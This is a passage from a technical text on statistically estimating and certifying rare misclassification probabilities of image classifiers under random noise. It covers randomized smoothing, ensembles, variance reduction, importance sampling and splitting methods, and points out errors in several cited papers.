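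A small Lipschitz constant also tends to bring the class scores closer together, which shrinks the radius. Computing L exactly is NP-hard for ordinary networks, and using an upper bound instead can greatly overestimate the variance, so Delattre and colleagues estimate the variance from samples. For each image, they choose the function that turns logits into scores. The candidates are the vote, softmax and sparsemax, which projects the logits onto the nearest set of probabilities, many of them exactly zero. Each is tried at 50 temperatures from 0.01 to 50. They use a pilot sample to pick the combination with the largest estimated radius, and a fresh sample to certify the radius.

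They tested this on a strong existing model that removes the noise with a diffusion model and then classifies the image with a vision transformer. Compared with counting votes on the same model, the method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1.0, with 100,000 copies and almost the same computing time. On ImageNet with 10,000 copies, the gains ranged from zero at radius 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points at radius 1.0. The 14.3% certified accuracy they report at radius 3 cannot come from the empirical Bernstein bound, because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 copies is 2.92, even at their largest noise level, σ = 1. The Clopper-Pearson bound on a vote can certify radii up to 3.20, so those images were presumably certified by voting.

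The selection step weakens the certificate in one respect, because the theorem covers only a smoothed classifier whose function and temperature are fixed. If the deployed system repeats the selection for every input, it may choose a different combination for a perturbed photograph, and the certificate computed on the original photograph does not cover that combination. Fixing a single combination for the whole dataset beforehand would avoid the problem.

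The choice of radius formula matters more for soft scores than for votes, because softmax gives every class some probability. On ImageNet, the small probabilities of about a thousand other classes can add up to more than 1/2 even when the top class is far ahead of each rival. Only the two-sided formula gives a radius in that case. In a comparison by Delattre and colleagues at σ = 0.5, the two-sided radius was 1.28 and the one-sided radius was 0.59. Their radii for σ of 0.4 and below exceed what 10,000 copies can certify, so the comparison shows at most the direction of the effect.

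A known Lipschitz constant can also enlarge the certificate. Smoothing alone limits the Lipschitz constant of the averaged soft score to 1/(σ√(2π)). Delattre and colleagues prove that combining this with a limit L on the unsmoothed score gives a limit up to 21% below the smaller of the two. They tested a CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 5, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. At radius 0.25, certified accuracy was 27.2% from the network's own Lipschitz constant, 28.2% from smoothing and 39.1% from both together. The first certificate, which needs no sampling, took 0.004 seconds per image, and the other two took 0.9 seconds.

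### Continuous scores with a few hundred copies

Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, uses much smaller samples. For each noisy copy, Liang subtracts the largest soft score among the other classes from the top class's soft score, instead of dividing α among the classes. The mean of this difference is never greater than the gap between the top class's mean and the runner-up's mean, so any lower bound on that mean is also a lower bound on the gap.

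On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and 100 copies, this raised certified accuracy at a threshold of 0.1, the smallest in the paper, from 40.0% to 41.9%, and at 0.5 from 15.7% to 17.3%. With 500 copies, the gains were below one percentage point. Liang compares only methods that average soft scores, so the experiment does not show whether either method would beat a vote on the same copies.

The paper reports larger gains, up to 34%, for a second estimator, but that estimator appears to average Φ⁻¹ of the individual soft scores, while the theorem requires Φ⁻¹ of their average. For example, if the soft score is 0.99 on half of the copies and 0.51 on the other half, the average score is 0.75 and its Φ⁻¹ is 0.67, but the average of the two Φ⁻¹ values is 1.18. Liang replaces Φ⁻¹ with a truncated series that lies closer to zero, which reduces the excess but does not rule it out. The paper also prints the empirical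 Bernstein bound with ln(1/α) instead of ln(2/α), which makes the interval slightly too narrow. These certificates should not count as valid without a corrected proof.

### Ensembles

An ensemble keeps the vote but reduces how often it changes. Horváth and colleagues train k networks that differ only in their random seed, average their logits on each noisy copy, and let the averaged logits cast one vote. Their analysis concerns the margin, the top class's logit minus a rival's. They split its variance into a part from the randomness of training and a part from the noise on the image, and each part shrinks by the factor

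(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

where ζ is the correlation between two networks for that part. Independent errors (ζ = 0) would divide the variance by k. With correlated errors the factor cannot fall below ζ, so after a few networks each additional one helps little.

Averaging reduces the variance of the margin without changing its mean, which moves the vote share away from 1/2. For the easier photograph, the margin has a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If the noise-related errors of ten networks have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the networks multiplies the variance by 0.55. The standard deviation falls to 0.89, the share of "cat" votes rises from 99.0% to 99.92%, and the true radius grows from 2.33σ to 3.15σ. With 100,000 forward passes in total, the ensemble can classify 10,000 copies and certify about 2.86σ. A single network can classify 100,000 copies but certify only 2.30σ, and classifying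 more copies could not raise this above 2.33σ.

Horváth and colleagues found a similar contrast using parameters estimated from 50 small residual networks on one CIFAR-10 image. Going from one network to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while giving the single network 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%. The gain from ensembling is largest near the decision boundary. When p_A is already close to 1, the number of copies limits the radius, so with the same total computation a single network can certify radii that the ensemble's smaller sample cannot reach. If the mean margin has the wrong sign, adding networks makes the ensemble wrong more consistently.

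They combined ten 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. For networks trained on noisy images, the average certified radius rose from 0.535 to 0.648, and certified accuracy rose from 42.2% to 49.8% at radius 0.5 and from 22.0% to 29.8% at radius 1.0. The gain was smaller for networks that more elaborate training had already made steadier. With the adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues, the average radius rose only from 0.707 to 0.730. On ImageNet, combining three networks raised the average radius from 0.875 to 0.968 at σ = 1. Combining three to five networks gave most of the improvement.

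An ensemble of k networks needs k forward passes per copy. Horváth and colleagues reduce this number by querying the networks in order of accuracy and stopping once the first K agree. With ten networks and K = 5, certification was 1.6 times faster with no loss of average radius. With K = 2 it was 3.25 times faster and kept 81% of the ensemble's gain. Combined with the staged sampling of the previous section, the reduction in computation reached a factor of 67 at a target radius equal to σ. At 3σ, where sampling can stop early for few images, the factor was 12, still slightly more than enough to offset running ten networks.

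The Clopper-Pearson bound stays valid because the ensemble, including its early-stopping rule, is itself a base classifier that casts one vote per copy. The result therefore applies only to the ensemble. It doesn't improve the estimate of p for any member network or provide a guarantee for one deployed alone.

### Making errors cancel

A tester evaluating a particular network cannot replace it with one whose output varies less under noise. Classical variance-reduction methods keep the average unchanged and rearrange the random draws or subtract part of their error. They work well on smooth quantities and badly on rare yes-or-no events, as the logit-gap model of the easier photograph shows. In this model the gap depends on the noise only through its component along one direction u, so the decision boundary is flat.

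Antithetic sampling uses every noise vector twice, once as ε and once as −ε. If ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, the variance is (1 + ρ) times that of the same number of independent copies. For the soft score at T = 1, ρ is −0.54, so the method needs fewer than half as many copies. For the vote, ρ cannot be lower than −p/(1 − p), the value it takes when ε and −ε never both cause a failure. With p near 0.01, pairing therefore saves at most about 1% of the copies. If the network fails whenever the noise is large in either direction, ρ is positive and pairing increases the variance.

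The two members of a pair are dependent, so the Clopper-Pearson bound no longer applies to the total count. Bernstein and betting bounds remain valid if the tester treats the average of each pair as one observation, although this halves n.

A control variate is a second quantity c whose exact mean under the noise is known. The tester averages I − β(c − mean of c) instead of the indicator I. The best β multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between I and c. The component u·ε, which has mean 0, is a natural choice for c. In the example, it removes 75% of the soft score's variance but only 7% of the vote's. At p of one in a million, it would remove about 0.002% of the vote's variance.

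A better control for the vote is another yes-or-no rule with a known failure probability, such as a flat approximation to the boundary. If the rule disagrees with the network on a fraction d of the copies, the difference between their votes has variance at most d. With d = 0.002, this is about a fifth of the vote's variance, but for a similar reduction with rarer failures, the approximation would have to disagree with the network far less often than the network fails. The difference takes the values −1, 0 and 1, which doubles the second term of the Bernstein margin. With 100,000 copies, the total margin is 0.0009, barely below the 0.0010 margin of the Clopper-Pearson bound on plain votes. The tester must also fix the rule and β before drawing the certification sample.

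Stratification divides the noise into regions of known probability and draws a fixed share of the copies from each. This removes the variance between regions and leaves the average variance within them. For an image with 3,072 numbers, splitting every axis in half would create 2^3072 regions, so a tester can stratify only a few directions. Ten equally probable slices along u reduce the variance of the vote by about 9%, because all the failures fall in one slice. Drawing more copies from that slice would reduce the variance far more, but that changes the sampling distribution, making it a form of importance sampling, which the next section covers.

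With proportional shares, the Clopper-Pearson bound remains valid because, by a 1956 theorem of Wassily Hoeffding, a count of independent events with unequal probabilities is no more likely to be extreme than a binomial count with the same mean. The bound doesn't become tighter, though.

Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random draws with points that fill the space evenly. With N points in d dimensions, its error for functions of bounded variation is at most of order (ln N)^d/N. This bound is too large to be useful when d = 3,072 and N = 100,000, and it does not apply to a vote with a slanted boundary, because such a vote has infinite variation. The method can still help if a smooth score depends mainly on a few directions and the tester assigns the first coordinates of the points to those directions.

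Deterministic points give no confidence interval, so the usual remedy is to randomize the whole set several times and compare the results. Splitting 100,000 copies into 100 randomized sets of 1,000 leaves only 100 independent observations. Even if all 100 agree exactly, the Bernstein margin at α = 0.001 is 0.18, and the largest radius that can be certified is 0.92σ.

### Integrating one direction exactly

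Conditional Monte Carlo suits a yes-or-no event better. It splits the noise into its component along a chosen direction u and the remainder, and draws only the remainder at random. Each draw defines a line through the space of images. If the network fails at exactly those points on the line where the component along u exceeds t, the failure probability on that line is Φ(−t/σ). The average of these probabilities over many lines is an unbiased estimate of p.

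The variance of a vote is the average variance within a line plus the variance of the failure probability between lines, and this method removes the first part. For a flat boundary perpendicular to u, every line has the same t, so one line gives p exactly, however small p is. For a curved boundary, the gain depends on how much t varies between lines and how well u matches the direction in which most failures lie. For example, u can be the direction of the nearest known adversarial example.

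Finding t by repeated halving takes perhaps 15 forward passes per line and assumes that the line crosses the boundary only once. If the network also fails in a small pocket nearer the photograph, the search can miss it, which makes the estimate of p too low. In a network made of linear pieces, a tester can find all the crossings by following the line through every piece, but this takes more computation.

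When the integral along each line is exact, the values are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Bernstein and betting bounds are valid, but they are weak for rare failures. If 10,000 lines all give a failure probability of one in ten million, the estimate may be excellent, but the Bernstein bound is only p < 0.0018. The sample could have missed a small fraction of lines on which the network almost always fails. Ruling that out takes about as many lines as direct sampling takes copies, unless the tester can prove an upper limit on the failure probability of every line.

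## Importance sampling

Every method so far draws its noisy copies from the original noise distribution, so failures are about as rare in the sample as they are under that noise. Importance sampling draws the copies from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common, and weights each failure to correct for the change.

### The reweighted estimator

Let φ(ε) be the density of the original noise at ε and q(ε) the density of the proposal. The failure probability is the integral of φ over F, the set of noise vectors that cause a failure. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the integral unchanged:

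p = ∫_F φ(ε) dε = ∫_F w(ε) q(ε) dε, where w(ε) = φ(ε)/q(ε).

The second integral is the average of I·w over draws from q, where I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester draws N noise vectors from q, runs the network on each, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by N. This estimate is unbiased if q is positive wherever φ is positive and the network fails. If q is zero on some part of F, no draws land there and the estimate is too low on average.

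The variance of a single weighted draw is

∫_F φ(ε)²/q(ε) dε − p².

The best possible proposal is the original noise restricted to failures, with density φ/p on F and zero elsewhere. Every draw from it fails and has weight exactly p, so the estimate has zero variance and a single draw gives p. The tester cannot use this proposal directly because its density depends on the unknown p, but a good proposal should resemble it. Making q too large in some region wastes some draws, but it is more dangerous to make q much smaller than φ inside F, because the ratio φ²/q then becomes huge and the variance can even be infinite.

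### A flat boundary 4.75 standard deviations away

Suppose the cat photograph lies 4.75σ from a flat decision boundary, in a direction u. Then p = Φ(−4.75), about one in a million. Direct sampling has a relative variance (the variance of one draw divided by p²) of (1 − p)/p, or about 983,000, so a relative error of 10% requires 98 million draws.

Now move the centre of the noise onto the boundary by adding 4.75σ in direction u to every draw. About half of the draws now fail. Let t be the component of the noise along u, in units of σ. The weight of a draw is

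w = exp(−4.75t + 4.75²/2).

A draw exactly on the boundary has weight 0.0000126, and the weight shrinks quickly beyond it. Failing draws have an average weight of about two in a million, and since half of the draws fail, the overall average is p. For a boundary at distance b (in units of σ) and a shift of length m in the same direction, the average squared weight of a draw, counting non-failures as zero, is

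e^(m²) Φ(−(b + m)).

With b = m = 4.75, the second moment is 6.4p², so the relative variance is about 5.4. A relative error of 10% then takes about 540 draws, compared with 98 million for direct Monte Carlo. Moving the centre slightly beyond the boundary reduces the number of draws by less than 1%.

The advantage grows as failures become rarer. At 6σ, direct sampling needs 101 billion draws, while sampling from the shifted noise needs about 690. The shifted estimator's relative variance grows roughly in proportion to the distance b, so it is asymptotically efficient but does not have bounded relative error.

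The number of draws does not depend on the size of the image, because the shift changes only the noise component along the direction u, and the densities of the other 3,071 components cancel in the weight. An image with 150,000 pixel values would also need 540 draws, provided that the tester knows u.

### Using an adversarial attack to find the direction

Structural engineers face the same problem when they estimate how often a component fails under random loads. Their standard low-computation method is the first-order reliability method (FORM), which *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes. The engineer transforms the inputs into independent standard normal variables, searches for the failure point closest to the origin, and replaces the failure surface with a flat one through that point. The engineer then computes the failure probability as Φ(−β),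 where β is the flat surface's distance from the origin.

When the noise is Gaussian, the first step only divides it by σ. The second step searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as many adversarial attacks do. *Statistical Reliability ML*, a software package from the French defence and electronics company Thales, offers FORM and importance sampling, and can use adversarial attacks to find the most probable failure point that both methods need.

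FORM uses no random draws, but its output doesn't show how much error comes from treating the boundary as flat. For Ford and colleagues' panda photograph, FORM would turn the distance of the "miniature poodle" attack into a probability of 0.9%, nine times the measured 0.1%. In high dimension, even a very slight curve can cause a much larger error. Suppose the boundary bends away from the photograph so gently that a sideways step of σ moves it back by only 0.0005σ. Noise shifts the photograph by about σ in each of 3,071 sideways directions, which together move the boundary back by about 1.5σ. FORM leaves out this shift, so when it gives a probability of one in a million, the true probability is about 6,000 times smaller.

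The second-order method, SORM, also corrects for curvature. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) attributes the low precision of both methods to the higher-order terms they omit, and considers the methods unsuitable for strongly nonlinear failure surfaces. Importance sampling around the same point avoids this bias because each draw is run through the network to check whether it fails. For the gently curved boundary, a proposal centred on the nearest failure point would take about 3,000 draws to reach a relative error of 10%.

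Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to guide the proposal distribution. They compare their method with FORM, SORM and importance sampling with a cross-entropy fit, and report accurate estimates for a variety of models on MNIST (small handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, whose larger inputs have 3,072 numbers each. They acknowledge that the method depends on the effectiveness of the attack and cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet.

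The flat-boundary case shows how strongly the result depends on the attack. An attack often stops at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one, and the next table shows what happens if the tester centres the noise there.

| Distance of the attack point | Relative variance per draw | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75σ, the nearest point | 5.4 | 540 |
| 4.99σ, 5% farther | 63 | 6,300 |
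| 5.23σ, 10% farther | 730 | 73,000 |
| 5.70σ, 20% farther | 131,000 | 13 million |

A boundary point 10% farther away than the nearest one lies 2.2σ to its side. If the proposal is centered on that point, most of the failure probability is at the edge of the region the proposal covers, where draws have large weights. A shorter shift along the same line reduces the variance, but even the best length leaves a relative variance of about 210. If the attack point is more than 24% farther away than the nearest boundary point, the variance is higher than that of direct sampling.

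### More than one failure region

A real network can fail in several separate regions. Noise in one direction might make it classify a cat image as a dog, and noise in another direction as a frog. A proposal centred on the dog boundary will almost never produce a sample classified as a frog. The usual solution is a mixture, which picks one of several centres at random for each draw.

The theory of large deviations gives a rule for choosing the centres. Let a be the most probable failure point, and consider the half-space beyond the plane through a that is perpendicular to the line from the photograph. On this half-space, the weight of a draw from noise centred at a is never more than

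exp(−‖a‖²/(2σ²)).

The weight has no such limit on the other side of the plane. In the flat example, a failure at the opposite point, −a, would have a weight of about 5 × 10¹⁴. If some failures lie outside the half-space, the tester finds the most probable of these, adds its half-space, and repeats until the half-spaces cover every failure. The points found this way are called dominating points, and a mixture of noise distributions centred on them is asymptotically efficient.

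This search can be exact for a network made of linear pieces. Bai and colleagues (2022) write each step as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each step excludes the half-spaces already found and looks for the most probable remaining failure. The formulation covers fully connected and convolutional layers, rectified linear units, pooling and normalization, as well as random forests. They assume Gaussian noise or a mixture of Gaussians and demonstrate the method on a classification model from a public repository of machine-learning datasets.

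Each additional dominating point requires another optimization, and some networks have very many dominating points. Bai and colleagues (2021) study such a case, a network that classifies MNIST digits. Across their motivating examples, leaving out some dominating points gave results similar to, and sometimes better than, including all of them.

Leaving some points out of an equal mixture can help because each remaining point gets more draws. Suppose there is one flat region at 4.75σ and 99 others at 6.5σ, all at right angles to one another. The 99 distant regions contribute only 0.4% of the failure probability. An equal mixture centred on all 100 regions sends 1% of its draws to the nearest one and needs about 64,000 draws for a relative error of 10%. A proposal centred on the nearest region alone reaches the same accuracy with 540 draws, apart from the 0.4% that it misses. The chance that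 any of those draws lands in a distant region, where its weight would be very large, is about two in a million.

Bai and colleagues proposed probabilistic efficiency for this kind of case, as a complement to bounded relative error. Their result requires the chosen point to be the most probable failure point overall. Unlike exact optimization, an attack that follows gradients from one starting point cannot establish this.

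### Learned failure regions

If the network is too large for exact optimization, the tester can fit a simpler model to the network's failures. Engineers already do this for simulations that take a lot of computation. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) builds on a method that fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, and uses it to approximate the ideal proposal distribution.

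*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduces Deep-PrAE, a version of importance sampling for systems that include neural networks, developed for testing self-driving software.

1. Draw a first sample from a broad distribution, such as a uniform one over a large box, and record which draws fail.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict failure.
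3. Lower the threshold at which this predictor reports a failure until the region it calls failing contains every true failure.
4. Find the dominating points of this enlarged region by repeated optimization.
5. Draw from an equal mixture centred on those points, and estimate the probability of the enlarged region.

Since the enlarged region contains every true failure, its probability is an upper bound on p. The last step uses only the predictor to check whether each draw lies in the region, so it needs no further runs of the system under test. A poor predictor makes the region too large and the bound too high, but the bound remains correct.

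Step 3 requires a strong assumption, orthogonal monotonicity: if an input fails, increasing any of its coordinates must produce another failure. So if a point doesn't fail, every point below it in all coordinates is safe too, and the tester can lower the threshold until every point predicted to be safe lies below such a point. The assumption suits some driving problems, where a higher speed and a shorter gap both make a crash more likely, but not pixel noise, since making a pixel brighter may favour "dog" in one image and "cat" in another. For an image classifier, the tester can still use Deep-PrAE to choose where to sample, but its upper bound is not proven.

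In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) allow any general-purpose sampler to supply the first-stage data. Under their relaxed efficiency certificate, the estimate must be unlikely to fall below p by more than a given fraction, and the number of draws must grow slowly as p falls. The certificate describes how the method behaves as failures become rarer, and is not a confidence bound computed from a particular run.

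A related method, from *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), estimates p itself instead of an upper bound and trains a deep network to produce the proposal. The paper reports needing 43 times fewer samples than direct sampling for a relative error of 10%, and an efficiency gain of more than 600 times on a traffic-sign classifier. Both gains are far below the factor of 182,000 in the flat example, where the direction is known and the failures are extremely rare.

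### Weights that explode in high dimension

Another approach fits the proposal to failing draws. The cross-entropy method starts with a loose definition of failure, such as a score s(x) of at least −2, and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the draws that meet it. It then samples from that mixture and repeats the fit with a higher threshold until the threshold reaches 0. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes each update as minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the ideal proposal and the mixture. The tester has to draw a fresh sample for the final estimate, because reusing the draws that the proposal was fitted to would make the estimate no longer exactly unbiased.

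A good fit can still give a bad estimator. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, take the probability that a standard normal variable X exceeds 4. The best-fitting Gaussian under the cross-entropy criterion has the mean and variance of X given that X exceeds 4, which are 4.23 and 0.047. But with a proposal of mean μ and variance v, the integral of φ²/q contains the factor

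exp(−x² + (x − μ)²/(2v)).

For large x, the exponent behaves like x²(1/(2v) − 1), which grows without limit if v is below 1/2. The fitted v is below 1/2, so the estimate has infinite variance. A draw at x = 6 would have a weight of about 1.5 million, while the quantity to estimate is 0.00003.

In one dimension, this may not matter. With 10,000 draws, the fitted proposal rarely reaches beyond x = 5, but the probability beyond 5 is less than 1% of the total, so a typical estimate would still be good. The larger problem appears when a mixture has many components. With 20 components, the unconstrained version of Lorek and colleagues' procedure estimated the probability that X lies above 4 or below −4 as 0.

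To prevent this collapse, the method requires every component of the mixture to have more than half the variance of the original noise in every direction, which provably makes the estimator's variance finite. The procedure first moves the mixture towards the failures without using weights, because they could be unstable at that stage, and then refits it with weights under the variance constraint. An optional last stage replaces the mixture with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, but the finite-variance proof does not cover this stage.

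Lorek and colleagues tested the method on seven problems with 2 to 100 dimensions and probabilities from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻³. Each estimate used 100,000 draws, not counting those used for fitting, and was repeated 20 times. Without the constraint, the first stage returned zero or an unusable number in at least 19 of the 20 runs on five of the problems. With the constraint, this never happened. For a flat boundary 3.5σ away in 100 dimensions, the constrained method had a relative error of 0.6%, compared with about 21% for direct sampling with the same number of draws. Shifting the noise along the known direction gives the same error, so the method learned the direction almost perfectly.

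The summary table lists a relative scatter of 0.4% for direct sampling on a problem with a failure probability of 4.8 in a million. That must be a mistake, because most runs of 100,000 draws would contain no failures.

One of the seven problems involves a neural network. Lorek and colleagues add noise to the parameters of a ResNet-18 image classifier through 62 random variables, and define failure as a loss above a threshold. This measures robustness to noise in the weights rather than in the image, and it involves far fewer dimensions than the 3,072 of a 32 × 32 colour image. The constrained estimates differed from one another by only about 0.7%, but they were about 5% away from a reference value of 6 in 100,000. If that reference comes from their 50 million direct draws, its standard error is about 2%. The gap may come from error in the reference, but a proposal that misses or overweights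 part of the failure region could also produce estimates that agree with one another and differ from the reference.

Even a finite variance can be too large for the estimate to be useful. Suppose that failure depends on a single direction and the proposal has 0.6 times the original variance in every other direction, which keeps the variance of the weights finite. Each irrelevant direction multiplies the average squared weight by 1.34, and 100 of them multiply it by about six trillion. For a CIFAR-10 image, increasing the noise's standard deviation by only 5% in all 3,072 directions would give weights that average 1 but have a variance of about 600,000. A proposal for images should therefore change the noise in a few directions and leave the rest unchanged. A mixture with full covariance matrices would also have about 4.7 million parameters to fit per component for an image of this size. Lorek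 and colleagues list this requirement as a limit of their method and suggest matrices with a simpler structure as an extension.

### A confident underestimate

An exploding weight at least shows up in the data when it occurs, but a missed failure region leaves no trace, as in the earlier example of a sampler centred at 4. Arief and colleagues prove the general form of that example in their 2020 paper. Let failure mean that X is at least b or at most −kb, where X is standard normal, and draw from a normal distribution centred at b. If k is below 3, the relative variance grows exponentially with b. The left-hand region contributes e^(b²)Φ(−(k − 1)b) to the average squared weight when k is above 1. Compared with p², this grows roughly as

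exp(b²(2 − (k − 1)²/2)),

and the exponent is positive exactly when k is below 3. Yet unless the number of draws also grows exponentially, the estimate will almost certainly be close to the probability of the right-hand region alone, and the error estimated from the draws will look acceptable.

No draws land in the missed region, so no diagnostic computed from the draws can show whether that region contains few of the failures or most of them. The effective sample size, a common measure of how evenly the weights are spread, has the same limitation.

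Arief and colleagues also construct examples in which the cross-entropy method converges to a proposal that misses a region. The method has to start with a milder version of the event, and a region that looks unimportant at that stage may stop receiving draws before the threshold reaches the real event.

A tester can reduce the risk of missing a failure region by running a separate attack for each rival class, nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet, and by starting each attack from several random points. Fitting the proposal several times and comparing the estimates also helps, although the estimates can agree because every fit missed the same region. Gradients make the search more effective, and in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, Tit, Furon and Rousset criticize earlier work for treating classifiers as black boxes when gradients are readily available.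 However, even a search that uses gradients cannot guarantee that every region has been found.

### Confidence bounds for weighted draws

The Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply directly to importance sampling, because weighted draws are not yes-or-no outcomes. If half of 10,000 shifted copies fail, the bound applies to the probability of failure under the shifted noise, which is about 0.5, rather than to p. If the tester knows the largest possible weight W, multiplying this bound by W gives a valid upper bound on p, since no failure counts for more than W. In the flat example, W is 0.0000126 and the upper bound on p is about 6.5 in a million, more than six times the true value.

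A bound that uses the actual weights is tighter. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for control systems, where the question is how often a system that starts from a supposedly safe state violates its specification. They use a defensive mixture, which takes a share λ of the draws from the original distribution and the rest from a proposal aimed at failures. The mixture's density is never below λφ, so no weight can exceed W = 1/λ. Dividing the weighted outcomes by W puts them between 0 and 1, where the empirical Bernstein inequality from the previous section applies. Scaling back multiplies the term that does not depend on the variance by W, so with probability at least 1 − α,

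p ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/α)/N) + 7W ln(2/α)/(3(N − 1)),

where m is the average weighted outcome and V its sample variance. The theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root, but the proof has it in the right place.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a car that must brake behind another. They computed which states would be safe if the car braked at 8 m/s², then simulated braking at only 3 m/s². The failures lay in a thin strip near the edge of the safe set and had a probability of 0.00845. The team found this strip by fitting a Gaussian process to simulated outcomes, and drew part of the sample from it. The error of their bound shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, while the error of the usual binomial bound shrank as 1/√N. The faster rate cannot continue indefinitely, because a defensive mixture always has some variance. If half of the draws come from the original distribution,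 the relative variance is about 1 for rare failures, even with a perfect proposal.

Their second test simulated a quadrotor, described by 12 state variables, that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million draws, 15% from the learned proposal, and α of one in a million, the upper bound was 0.0138. The binomial method gave 0.0143, and the true value was about 0.0137. By their formula, even a perfect proposal would typically give about 0.0139, so some of the reported gain may be due to chance.

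In both tests, failures are more common than in the flat example. For very rare failures, the last term of the bound dominates. At α = 0.001 it is about 17.7W/N, and W is at least 1 for any defensive mixture. The tester would therefore need at least 17.7 million draws to show that p is below one in a million, compared with 6.9 million clean draws for the Clopper-Pearson bound under direct sampling.

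A better inequality cannot close this gap unless the tester knows something about the network. Suppose the space of noise vectors is divided into a million regions of equal probability under the original noise. The proposal's probabilities for these regions add up to 1, so at least one region has a probability of at most one in a million under the proposal. A network could fail in that region as well as in the regions the tester knows about. With fewer than 6.9 million draws, the sample would miss that region with probability greater than 0.001, and any bound below one in a million would then be false too often. This argument holds for any proposal the tester fixes before drawing.

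This limitation also applies to randomized smoothing, where outputs in any other class count as failures. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies drawn from the original noise, all assigned the same class, and no proposal can reduce this number for an arbitrary base classifier. The defensive mixture still partly protects against missing a region. A region of probability r receives at least a fraction λr of the draws on average, so the tester will probably find it if λrN is well above 1.

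Suppose exact optimization proves that every failure in the flat example lies in the half-space beyond the nearest failure point. The tester can then centre all the noise on that point, without a defensive share, which lowers the maximum weight over failures from 1 or more to 0.0000126. With 10,000 draws and α = 0.001, the Bernstein bound is typically about 1.13 in a million, 11% above the true value. Direct sampling would need roughly 750 million draws for a bound this close. If the noise is an equal mixture centred on k dominating points, the maximum weight over failures is at most k·exp(−‖a‖²/(2σ²)), where a is the nearest of them.

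The mixed-integer programs of Bai and colleagues can supply such a proof, because their search ends only when no failure remains outside the half-spaces. The programs get harder to solve as the network grows, so this approach is realistic only for networks small enough to verify exactly. The variance constraint of Lorek and colleagues doesn't provide such a proof, because a component narrower than the original noise still allows importance weights of any size.

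Lorek and colleagues also compared their constraint with a defensive mixture that takes 10% of its draws from the original noise, on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. The relative scatter was 7.5% for the defensive mixture, 1.8% for the same fitting method with the variance constraint, and 0.7% for their full procedure. The defensive mixture was the least precise of the three, but it is the only one for which the tester knows the largest possible weight in advance.

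## Splitting a rare failure into more common steps

Importance sampling works well only if the tester knows roughly where the failures lie before drawing the final sample. Splitting finds them as it samples, using the score function s(x). It starts with ordinary noisy copies, keeps the ones that came closest to changing their label, makes new copies from those, and repeats until many copies fail.

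### From one small probability to several larger ones

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the idea in 1951, in a paper on estimating how many particles pass through a barrier. Very few simulated particles reach the far side, so whenever one had travelled far enough, Kahn and Harris split it into several and let each continue on its own random path. For a noisy photograph, the score can take the place of distance. According to *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2011), Au and Beck were apparently the first to use splitting on a static problem like this one, where nothing moves over time. They called their method subset simulation and didn't connect it to splitting, so researchers on rare events overlooked their work.

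The tester chooses levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 for the score. A failing copy has a score of at least 0, so it has also passed every lower level, and

p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)),

where the bar means "given that". Take the flat boundary at 4.75σ, for which p is one in a million. Levels at distances of 1.28σ, 2.33σ, 3.09σ, 3.72σ, 4.26σ and 4.75σ towards the boundary make each of the six factors equal to 0.1. An estimate of a probability of 0.1 from 10,000 draws has a relative variance of 0.0009. Six independent estimates together have about 0.0054, which is a relative error of 7.3% from 60,000 draws. Direct sampling needs 185 million draws for the same accuracy.

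The last factor is hard to estimate because it requires noisy copies that have already passed 4.26σ, and drawing from the original noise would take 100,000 draws for each copy kept. Splitting instead reuses the copies that pass each level. These already follow the right distribution, the original noise restricted to scores above that level, but only 1,000 of the 10,000 remain. The tester therefore duplicates them until there are 10,000 again and moves each one slightly so that the duplicates differ.

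The moves use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution by small random steps. The tester proposes a small random change to a copy and runs the network on the result. Under uniform noise, the tester accepts the change if the copy stays within the allowed ball and its score stays at or above the level; otherwise the copy stays unchanged. Under Gaussian noise, the tester also rejects some changes that lead to less probable noise. The moves preserve the restricted distribution, so they only need to make the duplicates independent of one another.

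### The adaptive algorithm

The levels that give factors of 0.1 are not known in advance, so Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version that sets each level from the current scores. The user chooses the number of copies N, the share ρ of copies that survive each level, the number of moves T, and the smallest probability of interest, P_min.

1. Draw N copies from the original noise and compute their scores. Set the running estimate of p to 1.
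2. Set the next level to the score that a share ρ of the copies reach, or to 0 if that score is positive.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of copies at or above the level.
4. If the running estimate is below P_min, stop and report 0.
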